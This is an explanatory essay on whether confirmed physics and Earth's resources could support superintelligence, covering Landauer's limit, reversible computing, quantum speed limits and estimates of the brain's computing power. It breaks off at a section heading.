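# Whether Known Physics and Earth's Resources Are Enough for Superintelligence

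## The claim and what would make it true

A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. No one has built one. The known-physics claim is that engineers could build one from the matter and energy available on Earth, using only physical laws that experiments have already confirmed. This excludes proposals that depend on effects no one has observed, such as computing with wormholes. Evidence for the claim comes from several fields, including thermodynamics, neuroscience, chip engineering and energy statistics.

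### What the machine would have to do

A weak definition of superintelligence would make the claim too easy to satisfy, since a pocket calculator already beats every human at long division. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, across virtually all areas of human activity. This excludes systems that excel in a single domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The system must also be perhaps ten or more times faster, so that a problem that would occupy a whole research field for a decade takes it about a year at most.

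The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because a human team with unlimited tools and time could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. No machine could then ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, in which a large group of humans working with the machine must do no better than the machine alone. They set it aside, partly because humans who extend their abilities with AI could make it much harder to pass.

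The definition leaves the machine's form open, so one superintelligence could be millions of copies of a program working in parallel rather than a single fast mind. It also does not have to be perfect. AIXI is a theoretical optimal learning agent that no computer can run exactly, and Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence below it on the same scale. A superintelligence has to outperform human institutions, whose abilities are finite, by a wide margin.

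### What "known physics" covers

Physics is incomplete, since nobody knows what dark matter is made of and no experiment has confirmed a theory of quantum gravity. "Known physics" therefore has to mean theory that experiments have already confirmed in the conditions where the machine would work. For a computer built from ordinary atoms and running at ordinary energies, that is what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.

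Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argued that the quantum field theory of the known particles and forces is accurate and complete for everyday life, which he takes to include biology, chemistry and technology. Unlike Newton's law of gravity, whose failure astronomers had to discover from Mercury's orbit, a modern field theory comes with a range of energies over which it should hold. Within that range, Carroll argued, experiments have ruled out new particles and forces except those too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.

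He says this is a good reason but not a proof. He also says that understanding particles does little to explain psychology or economics. That caveat matters for superintelligence because an engineer can know every law that governs a chip and still not know which program to run on it.

### Four steps

The known-physics claim breaks down into four steps:

1. Human thought is a physical process of a known kind.
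2. Physics permits computers far more powerful than the brain.
3. Earth can supply the materials and energy to build and run them.
4. Engineers can turn computing on that scale into intelligence.

The claim depends on some of the four requirements more than others. If thought depended on undiscovered physics, as Roger Penrose has proposed for consciousness, the claim would lose its best piece of evidence, the brain, which is a working example of intelligence in ordinary matter. It could still be true, because a machine might get the same results by other means, as chess programs do. The claim depends more on powerful hardware and on enough material and energy. If a physical limit, such as the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases information (the Landauer limit), capped computing just above the level of the brain, the claim would be in serious doubt however human thought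 works.

Speed, mass and power are physical quantities, so theory and measurement can settle much of what there is to know about hardware and supply. Intelligence is harder to define and measure. Genewein and colleagues ask separately how much computing power will exist and how it will translate into capabilities, and they call the second question hard to answer. Sandberg (1999) drew the same distinction much earlier in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of the physical limits on planet-sized computers. He listed the difficulty of writing efficient and correct software among the "software limits" and left them out of his calculations. The claim requires adequate hardware, adequate supply and a successful conversion of computing power into intelligence, so it can be no more probable than the least likely of the three.

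### Units

Comparing brains, chips and power stations requires a few units. An operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. A person adding up a shopping bill by hand does roughly one operation per second, and would need about 32 million years to do 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros). An operation on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, needs less circuitry and energy than one on 64-bit numbers, so a fair comparison states the precision of the numbers used.

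A joule is about the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre. A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second, so a 10-watt LED bulb uses ten joules every second. A computer's energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, calculated by dividing its operations per second by its power in watts. For example, a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 1,000 watts performs 10¹² operations per joule.

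An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A car at 50 kilometres per hour is one order of magnitude faster than a pedestrian at 5. Estimates of what a brain does or what a future computer might do often disagree by several orders of magnitude, so a conclusion based on them is unreliable unless it would still hold if they were wrong by that much.

### Three meanings of "reachable"

People who call superintelligence reachable may mean that physical law permits it, that people could build it with foreseeable engineering, or that someone will probably build it by some date. The claim that known physics and Earth's resources are enough concerns only the first two meanings and does not imply any date.

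Physical laws can permit something in a weak or a strong sense. The laws of motion do not forbid a cloud of atoms from falling together by chance into a working computer, but nobody could make use of that. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposed to rebuild fundamental physics around which transformations can be caused to happen and which cannot. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) explains that dynamical laws permit a process if it occurs spontaneously from suitable starting conditions, but a task is possible only if the laws allow arbitrarily accurate approximations to a "constructor", meaning something that brings the transformation about and keeps its ability to do so again. Constructor theory is a research programme, not a settled part of physics, but one can use this distinction without accepting the rest of the theory. The known-physics claim needs the strong sense,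 because it requires a dependable way to make the machine and keep it running.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular machines, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of what engineers could build before they have the tools to build it. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing its subject as the "timeless implications of known physical law", in contrast to human actions, which happen at particular times. His standard example is the rocket. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, but they lacked the metalworking and practical experience to make one. Those who studied the question were still confident, correctly, that multistage chemical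 rockets could reach orbit.

The rocket is a good example for hardware but a weaker one for intelligence. An engineer can calculate in advance the height and speed needed to reach orbit, but no equation gives the amount of computing at which a machine outperforms ten thousand experts. The rocket was also chosen after it had succeeded, and schemes that looked sound on paper but failed are used less often as examples. The Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announced a lecture by Drexler, was suitably modest in describing the method as answering "a limited yet illuminating range of questions" about physical technology.

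When something happens depends on money, policy and choice as well as on nature. No crew landed on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972, though neither physics nor engineering prevented it. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown, through regulation or public backlash, among the things that could delay superintelligence. Such a slowdown would not affect whether the known-physics claim is true.

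Popular accounts tend to mix these meanings. In his book *Physics of the Impossible*, the physicist Michio Kaku sorts common science fiction ideas into three classes. Class I technologies are impossible today but could arrive soon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The impossible physics of Harry Potter*. A review in the Los Angeles Times (2008) puts time machines and travel through wormholes in Class II, which might take up to millions of years, and perpetual motion in Class III, which would require a fundamental shift in physics. Kaku ranks ideas partly by how long they might take and partly by how well they fit present theory, but a machine could be fully consistent with known physics and still be a thousand years away.

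### Upper and lower bounds

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) offers a useful way to reason about computers that do not exist yet. Bostrom needed to know how much computing power a technologically mature civilisation would have. He observed that upper bounds are hard to trust because physicists lack a "theory of everything", so nobody can exclude new phenomena that would let a computer exceed today's theoretical limits. One can set lower bounds with much greater confidence "by assuming only mechanisms that are already understood". He also noted that his argument works just as well for someone who expects the necessary technology to take hundreds of thousands of years.

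Bostrom cited Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. He gave estimates for the human brain ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The sugar cube exceeds even the highest of these by a factor of 10,000, so the disagreement among them does not affect the comparison. He also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculated upper limit of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, but Bostrom's argument did not rely on anyone getting near that limit.

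A lower bound of this sort is only as reliable as the mechanism it assumes. Nobody has built the sugar-cube computer, and the figure leaves out cooling and power supply, which is a large omission for something so dense. Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations per second is for a computer with the mass of a large planet, so it has no bearing on what Earth could spare. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a firmer lower bound based on ordinary transistors. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If imitating one neural spike took a thousand switching steps in a row, a machine could still think about 10,000 times faster than a person. This bound applies only to speed, and running a thought faster does not improve it. The page also acknowledges that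 scientists do not agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron's decision to fire.

Future discoveries could show that more is possible than known physics allows. If Carroll is right, they could not rule out what it already allows chips to do, because new physics would leave the Core Theory intact in the conditions where chips operate. Bridges, for example, did not become weaker when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. Some ideas that look exotic also turn out to need only known physics. In 1999 Sandberg grouped quantum computing with black-hole computers and wormholes as "exotic physics", but laboratories have since built small quantum computers using laws that were already well confirmed when he wrote.

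There is a puzzle here about how strong the known-physics claim is. Write K for "superintelligence is reachable with known physics" and S for "superintelligence is reachable somehow". K implies S, so K can never be the more probable of the two:

P(K) ≤ P(S)

The difference in probability between S and K is the probability that known physics falls short and some undiscovered effect makes up for it. Nobody can estimate that with any confidence, because nobody can test an undiscovered effect. So although K is a stronger claim than S, nearly all the available evidence for S is also evidence for K.

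K does not imply a claim of the form "superintelligence is reachable by means of the undiscovered effect X", so K could be far more likely than such a claim. For the claim to be true, X must exist, people on Earth must be able to control it, and it must help with computing. There must also be some way to turn computing into intelligence, which K requires too. A sufficiently powerful X might make that last part easier by letting brute-force search replace clever software, but this is not evidence that X exists.

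## What the laws of physics allow a computer to do

A computer must release heat when it erases information. Its energy limits how fast it can change from one state to another, its size and energy limit how much information it can store, and no signal can cross it faster than light. These limits are far above common estimates of the brain's computing power, but that alone does not show that anyone can build a computer that comes close to them.

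### The heat released by erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that a computer must release heat when it discards information. He called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. Most processors discard as much as one bit per gate every clock cycle, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

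The simplest irreversible operation resets a bit to 1 whatever it held before. Landauer pictured the bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill, with the left valley meaning 0 and the right meaning 1. An operator who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side, so the move uses no net energy. If the particle is already on the right, the operator does nothing. But these are two different procedures, and a computer applies the same one whatever the bit holds. Without friction, no single procedure can do both. If it were run backwards, a particle starting at rest in the right valley would have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome for each starting point. Some energy therefore has to leave the bit as heat.

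Counting states gives the minimum amount:

1. Before the reset the bit may be 0 or 1. If W microscopic arrangements of its parts correspond to each value, it has 2W possible arrangements.
2. After the reset the bit is 1, so only W arrangements remain.
3. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The bit's entropy therefore falls by k ln 2W − k ln W = k ln 2.
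4. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the computer does not reduce the total energy needed on Earth. At 3 kelvin the limit is a hundred times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator in a 300-kelvin room would use 99 joules to remove each joule of heat, so the total would be the same as at room temperature.

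The count above treats the bit as random, but in an ordinary program the input determines its value. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why erasing it still takes energy. When the barrier between the two paths disappears, a particle that was confined to one of them can move through both. Its entropy rises by k ln 2, the same increase per atom as when a gas leaks into twice its original volume, and the machine must then do work to confine the particle again. Erasing random data moves entropy from the bit to the surroundings, while erasing known data creates new entropy that a different program could avoid.

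Some philosophers of physics have challenged the limit. Much of the dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that would turn heat into work by observing individual molecules. Bennett (1982) argued that the demon fails because it must erase the record of each measurement to make room for the next. John Earman and John Norton then described a demon that never seems to erase anything, since it runs one subroutine when the molecule is on the left and another when it is on the right. Bennett replied that both subroutines jump back to the same instruction, which discards a bit, as overwriting memory would, because the demon then has no record of which subroutine it ran.

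In *Eaters of the lotus*, Norton (2005) also objected that Landauer's limit had been proved precisely only for erasure methods that include an irreversible expansion, and that nobody had shown every method must include one. Bennett concedes that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, though he still finds it useful. Laboratory tests on single bits have so far agreed with the principle. If Norton is right, some computers could erase information with less heat than Landauer thought, which would strengthen the claim that known physics is enough for superintelligence.

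A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred gates, so 1,000 erasures per 8-bit operation is a generous estimate. At that rate, the limit would require a machine performing 10¹⁵ such operations per second, the brain-equivalent used here, to release only about 3 milliwatts of heat. One watt would be enough for roughly 350 brain-equivalents, or for three or four if the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the highest estimate that Bostrom cited.

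### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that this was wrong because only operations that lose information must release this heat. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so its output determines its input. It therefore loses no information and in principle need not release any heat.

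A reversible gate can compute AND, which is irreversible on its own. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The first two bits don't change, so no information is lost, and applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

Landauer had described a similar three-bit device in 1961 but doubted that it would lead to a useful computer. Each gate would need a fresh 0 as input and would leave extra bits behind. A long program would fill the machine with these bits, and resetting them for the next run would dissipate as much energy as the erasures the program had avoided.

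Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973 in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*. The computer runs the program forwards and records a history of every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is reversible because subtracting the answer would make that memory blank again. Finally, it runs the program backwards, using up the history, until the working memory is blank and only the input and the answer remain. If these come to a million bits and the program takes 10¹⁵ steps, the machine eventually has to erase a million bits instead of about 10¹⁵.

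Bennett's 1973 reversible machine takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary one and may need a large amount of temporary storage to record the history of its computation. Later programming methods trade time against memory.

Running a physical device reversibly also means running it slowly. In what Bennett calls Brownian machines, random thermal motion carries the parts through their steps while a weak force pushes them forwards. The heat per step is proportional to that force and falls towards zero as the machine slows down. If a device running ten times slower releases a tenth as much heat per step, ten such devices do the same work per second as the original and together release a tenth of its heat, but they require ten times the hardware. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed a faster alternative that computes with colliding hard spheres and loses no energy, but it works only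 in perfect isolation from heat and noise.

Even a reversible computer produces heat when it corrects errors, because it has to discard the information they contain. Lloyd puts the minimum heat at εkT ln 2 joules per second, where ε is the number of errors corrected per second and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Reversible computing therefore removes the Landauer limit on the computation itself but not on error correction. The claim that known physics is enough for superintelligence does not depend on reversible computing, since irreversible machines could in principle run hundreds of brain-equivalents per watt.

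### Energy and speed

Landauer's limit concerns energy that becomes heat. Quantum mechanics separately limits how fast a computer can run, based on the energy it contains, whether or not any of that energy is released. Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat the change from one state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of a computation, because a bit is of little use if its 0 might be mistaken for a 1.

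Margolus and Levitin (1997), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system needs at least a time

t ≥ h/4E

to make such a change. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes per second. That rate applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of different states, which is more like a real computation, the maximum in *Energy as Computing* is half as high, or 3 × 10³³ per second.

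An older bound, by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, has the same form but uses the spread in the system's energy instead of the average. Both bounds apply, so the longer of the two times is the limit. Levitin and Toffoli showed that this combined bound is tight, so improving on it requires further assumptions.

The theorem is about changes in the state of a whole system, and treating these changes as useful operations is an additional assumption. The maximum rate is also harder to reach for a machine with many parts. *The role of entanglement in dynamical evolution* (Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, 2002) found that such a system generally needs entanglement, a quantum correlation between its parts, to evolve as fast as its energy allows. Ordinary chips do not maintain entanglement between their transistors.

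In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit for matter. He assumed that a computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², and that the uncertainty principle allows at most E/h bits per second. This gives

rate ≤ mc²/h

or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics have faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which does not say how long a measurement must take. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a more secure result of the same kind. Applied to the same mass, it allows 4mc²/h changes per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure, so the flaw in his reasoning hardly matters for the conclusion.

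### Size, memory and delay

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information can fit inside a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. E includes the energy of the mass itself, and the object's own gravity must be weak.

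Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining an object falling into a black hole. If the object held more information than the formula allows, the black hole would gain less entropy than the object had, violating the second law of thermodynamics. The argument is persuasive, but no one has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the bound has less experimental support than the Landauer limit. The bound is also far above what anything an engineer might build would store. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and storing one bit on each would reach less than one part in 10¹⁷ of the bound.

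A large computer has another problem, which is that its parts are far apart. A signal needs at least

t = 2R/c

to cross a machine of radius R. For a machine ten centimetres wide this is a third of a nanosecond, about one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. Crossing a data centre one kilometre wide takes about 10,000 cycles, and crossing a machine as wide as the Earth takes 43 milliseconds, or nearly 130 million cycles.

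The delay restricts large machines to work that can be divided among parts that rarely need to exchange data, though it does not reduce the number of operations a machine can perform. A calculation in which every step needs the previous result gains nothing from a computer the size of a planet. Superintelligence does not obviously require that kind of calculation at a planetary scale, since it could consist of millions of copies of a program. A delay of 43 milliseconds between copies is short compared with the seconds human experts wait for a reply in conversation, or the days they wait for one by post.

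### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer, the "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, for which the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This limit does not depend on the number of gates, because dividing the energy among more gates slows each one in proportion.

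Lloyd did not use the Bekenstein bound to calculate the memory. He worked out how much entropy a litre of space can hold if it contains that much energy, since entropy measures the number of states available to store information. Most of the energy would be in the form of radiation, so he used the formula for a hot gas of photons:

E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³)

where V is the volume. Solving for T gives 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin, about forty times hotter than the centre of the Sun. The entropy of this gas is 4E/3T. Dividing by k ln 2 converts that into 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise the answer slightly, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, so it would flip billions of times before a signal could cross the machine.

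This is an upper limit rather than a design. To use all its energy, the computer must convert its entire mass into radiation, which would release as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT. Lloyd assumes that the operator can completely control the state of this radiation and shield it from every outside disturbance. He acknowledges that such control is "certainly not possible in current practice" and observes that designers of quantum computers use low energies and temperatures because they need control.

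Heat would be a problem even with perfect control. Lloyd calculated that the machine could radiate errors from its surface only fast enough to tolerate at most about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, energy would have to flow through a box the size of a milk carton at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concluded that any real machine would have to run more slowly.

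Lloyd also considered a version made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each nucleus. The electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This machine does not have to explode, but it is still far from a design. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so its operations would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Getting data in and out is also hard. At 10¹² bits per second, reading even 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years.

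At the opposite extreme, Lloyd imagined compressing the kilogram into a black hole. It would perform the same number of operations per second on only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody has the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether a black hole can compute at all, so this version lies outside known physics.

### Recent attempts to put a price on intelligence

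The limits so far apply to operations and bits. Some recent papers try to connect them to intelligence.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence I as a weighted total of its scores on a fixed list of tasks, and then asks how many watts each unit of I costs. The central result is

P/I ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ)

where P is power, τ is the running time, and F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the Landauer limit. The remaining symbol, α, comes from an assumption that intelligence can never exceed α times the number of irreversible operations. Given that assumption, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

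This assumption is questionable. Perrier argues that planning is irreversible because it involves merging imagined futures and overwriting memory, but Bennett's method lets a computer run any deterministic planning program reversibly and get the same answers. A machine using this method would get the same scores with almost no irreversible operations, so no fixed α would hold for all machines. Perrier lists the link between intelligence and irreversibility as a limitation of the work. Nobody has measured α either, so the formula does not give a figure in watts.

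Perrier's two further theorems, on the efficiency of changing state and of adapting, are less secure and are better read as sketches than as established limits. Their derivations use approximate steps and drop smaller terms. In the final inequalities, one term on the right-hand side is divided by time and the other is not, so the two terms have different units.

A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), studies reusable structure, such as an AI's trained weights, that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. In the paper's model, a machine whose structure contains b bits of information about a class of problems can solve them at most about 2ᵇ times faster, up to a constant factor. Twenty bits could therefore give a speed-up of roughly a million times. The proof assumes that solving a problem means searching for a program, and that the work doubles with each extra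 bit of the program's length. Other ways of solving problems need not follow that rule.

Perrier adds that writing such information into a machine takes a minimum amount of energy, set by Landauer's limit, so the machine must solve enough problems to make up for it. This minimum is tiny. A trillion 8-bit weights hold 8 × 10¹² bits, and writing them over old data at 300 kelvin would release at least 23 billionths of a joule as heat. Real training uses vastly more energy, for reasons unrelated to this limit.

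In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure learning by how many new bits about the structure of its environment a system retains per joule. They prove that a system that reuses its memory and ends each cycle with the same entropy it started with can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 kelvin. The proof relies on an earlier result in the thermodynamics of learning, which has its own assumptions about how the learner and its data interact.

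They also prove that the limit disappears if the energy needed to blank the machine's memory isn't counted. A machine supplied with blank memory can copy n bits from its environment reversibly, and so learn all of them while releasing as little heat as one likes. They have not proved their corresponding limit on control, which is how many bits of influence a system can have on its surroundings per joule, and they offer it only as a yardstick.

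Takahashi and Hayashi, for example, compare two models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger one predicts a test text better, saving about 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Over a billion tokens this comes to 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, for about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules of extra training energy, or 0.1 bits per joule. Comparing this figure with 3.5 × 10²⁰ doesn't show that AI could become 10²¹ times more efficient, because the figure depends on the choice of a billion tokens, and choosing two billion would double it. The comparison between models is useful for ranking them under the same rules, but not for measuring how far they are from a physical limit.

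### What a ceiling can rule out

Physical limits are most useful when they rule something out. No room-temperature machine can perform 10²¹ erasures per joule, whatever its design. Limits can also show that a trend must end. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that processors doubled their energy efficiency every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and estimates that continued doubling would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years. After that, only reversible chips could become more efficient.

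Ruling out infinite growth in an AI's capability is much easier than ruling out superintelligence, which requires only a finite lead over human experts. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power, memory and the heat released by erasing data to find conditions under which a self-improving AI's capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. The result depends on the paper's equation for how capability grows. Even if that equation is right, a machine could satisfy all these limits and still be superintelligent.

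Lloyd's upper limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is almost no guide to what engineers can achieve, because a high limit is weak evidence that anything near it can be built. The Landauer limit is more useful because it applies to ordinary chips at ordinary temperatures, and it allows hundreds of brain-equivalents per watt. Known physics therefore does not cap computing near the brain's level, unless the brain does far more computing than usually estimated.

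A large number of operations also does not guarantee a solution to any particular problem. Even Lloyd's computer, testing one combination per operation, would need about 94 years to try every combination of 200 on-off switches.

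## The human brain as evidence

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and consists of ordinary atoms. It can learn languages, prove theorems and design aircraft, so the laws of physics must permit an object that does these things. For this reason, the brain is often called the existence proof for human-level intelligence. If it works by known physics, which Roger Penrose disputes, then known physics is enough for intelligence at that level.

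### What a working brain proves

No single person matches the best human at every task. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that this leaves a gap in the argument. If a brain could hold only the knowledge needed for one career, a machine that could do every job would need much more storage than a brain and might cost much more to run. AI Impacts answers this by using the whole human population as the example. Together, people can do any task as well as the person who is best at it, using only that person's labour.

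The existence proof is also not direct evidence about what is possible above the human level. Some tasks leave little or no room for improvement. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody could choose lunch from a menu much better than an ordinary diner does. AI Impacts argues that many tasks leave more room, and that a machine could do even tasks like these faster or more cheaply. It says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks.

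Some things that exist can't be reproduced. For example, no engineer could recreate the exact configuration of the water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes, because nobody could specify the position of every drop or stop small errors from growing. AI Impacts sees no sign that intelligence is like this. A brain keeps working despite noise and damage, and people whose brains differ in the details of their wiring can do the same jobs, so a copy would not need to be exact. People's ability to make new brains by having children doesn't show that they can build a different kind of intelligent machine.

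### How much computing would match a brain

The most detailed attempt to quantify the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. His estimates are in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers written in a form like scientific notation.

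Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough to do what a brain does, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel and be confident that this number was enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

The method he trusts most starts from the brain's parts. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called an axon, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. The calculation goes as follows:

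1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about one operation. Allowing up to 100 covers some possible complications.
4. The total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second.

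Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on the firing rate, and many earlier ones assumed a higher rate. AI Impacts also puts the average at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Its estimate from the human cortex's energy use, about 0.16 spikes per second, is near the bottom of that range.

Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning as well as ordinary signalling, partly because many of the changes in learning happen slowly. He also assumes that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, would add little to the total. If he is wrong about either, the range is too low. One group of researchers needed a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, and scaling that network up to the whole brain would take about 10²¹ operations per second. The range could also be too high, since neurons are noisy and many of them may do the same work.

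A second method starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and recent neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, and the neural network figures give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

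Carlsmith made a similar estimate from a program that recognises objects in pictures. It uses about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at a person's rate of ten images per second. He had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the program would need to match a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and they give a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

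He also considered how fast information moves around the brain. A comparison with a graphics chip suggested 10¹⁴ operations per second or less, and one with supercomputers suggested 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he did not check either comparison.

In Carlsmith's personal judgement, 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned in the full report that the experts he consulted may lean towards low figures and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

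The estimates also assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every step. The estimates exclude the computation needed to find the right program. An image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹.

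### Twenty watts at the Landauer limit

Carlsmith's remaining method compares the brain's power with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At 300 kelvin, 20 watts is enough for

20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures per second. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one has to discard about eight bits, so ten erasures per operation is close to the least that an irreversible machine could manage. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, such a machine would make 10¹⁶ erasures per second, and 20 watts would allow 700,000 times as many.

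This margin depends on how many operations per second it takes to match a brain. It is 70 million if the number is 10¹³, and 7,000 if it is 10¹⁷. At 10²¹ the margin disappears, and a machine at the Landauer limit would need 29 watts, somewhat more than the brain uses. Real multiplying circuits discard bits at almost every gate. If each operation takes 1,000 erasures, all the margins are a hundred times smaller, but even at 10²¹ operations per second the machine would need only 2,900 watts, about as much as an electric kettle.

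These margins show how much a machine could do with the brain's power. They do not show that the brain wastes energy by the same factor, because nobody knows whether it computes with anything like 8-bit arithmetic. The limit does not strictly cap the brain's computing either, since a computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasures. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching a brain takes more operations than the limit would allow. Several experts he consulted were confident of this, and he found their strongest arguments to be those about how much energy the brain's hardware is likely to use for each operation needed to imitate it.

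### Limits that a machine would not share

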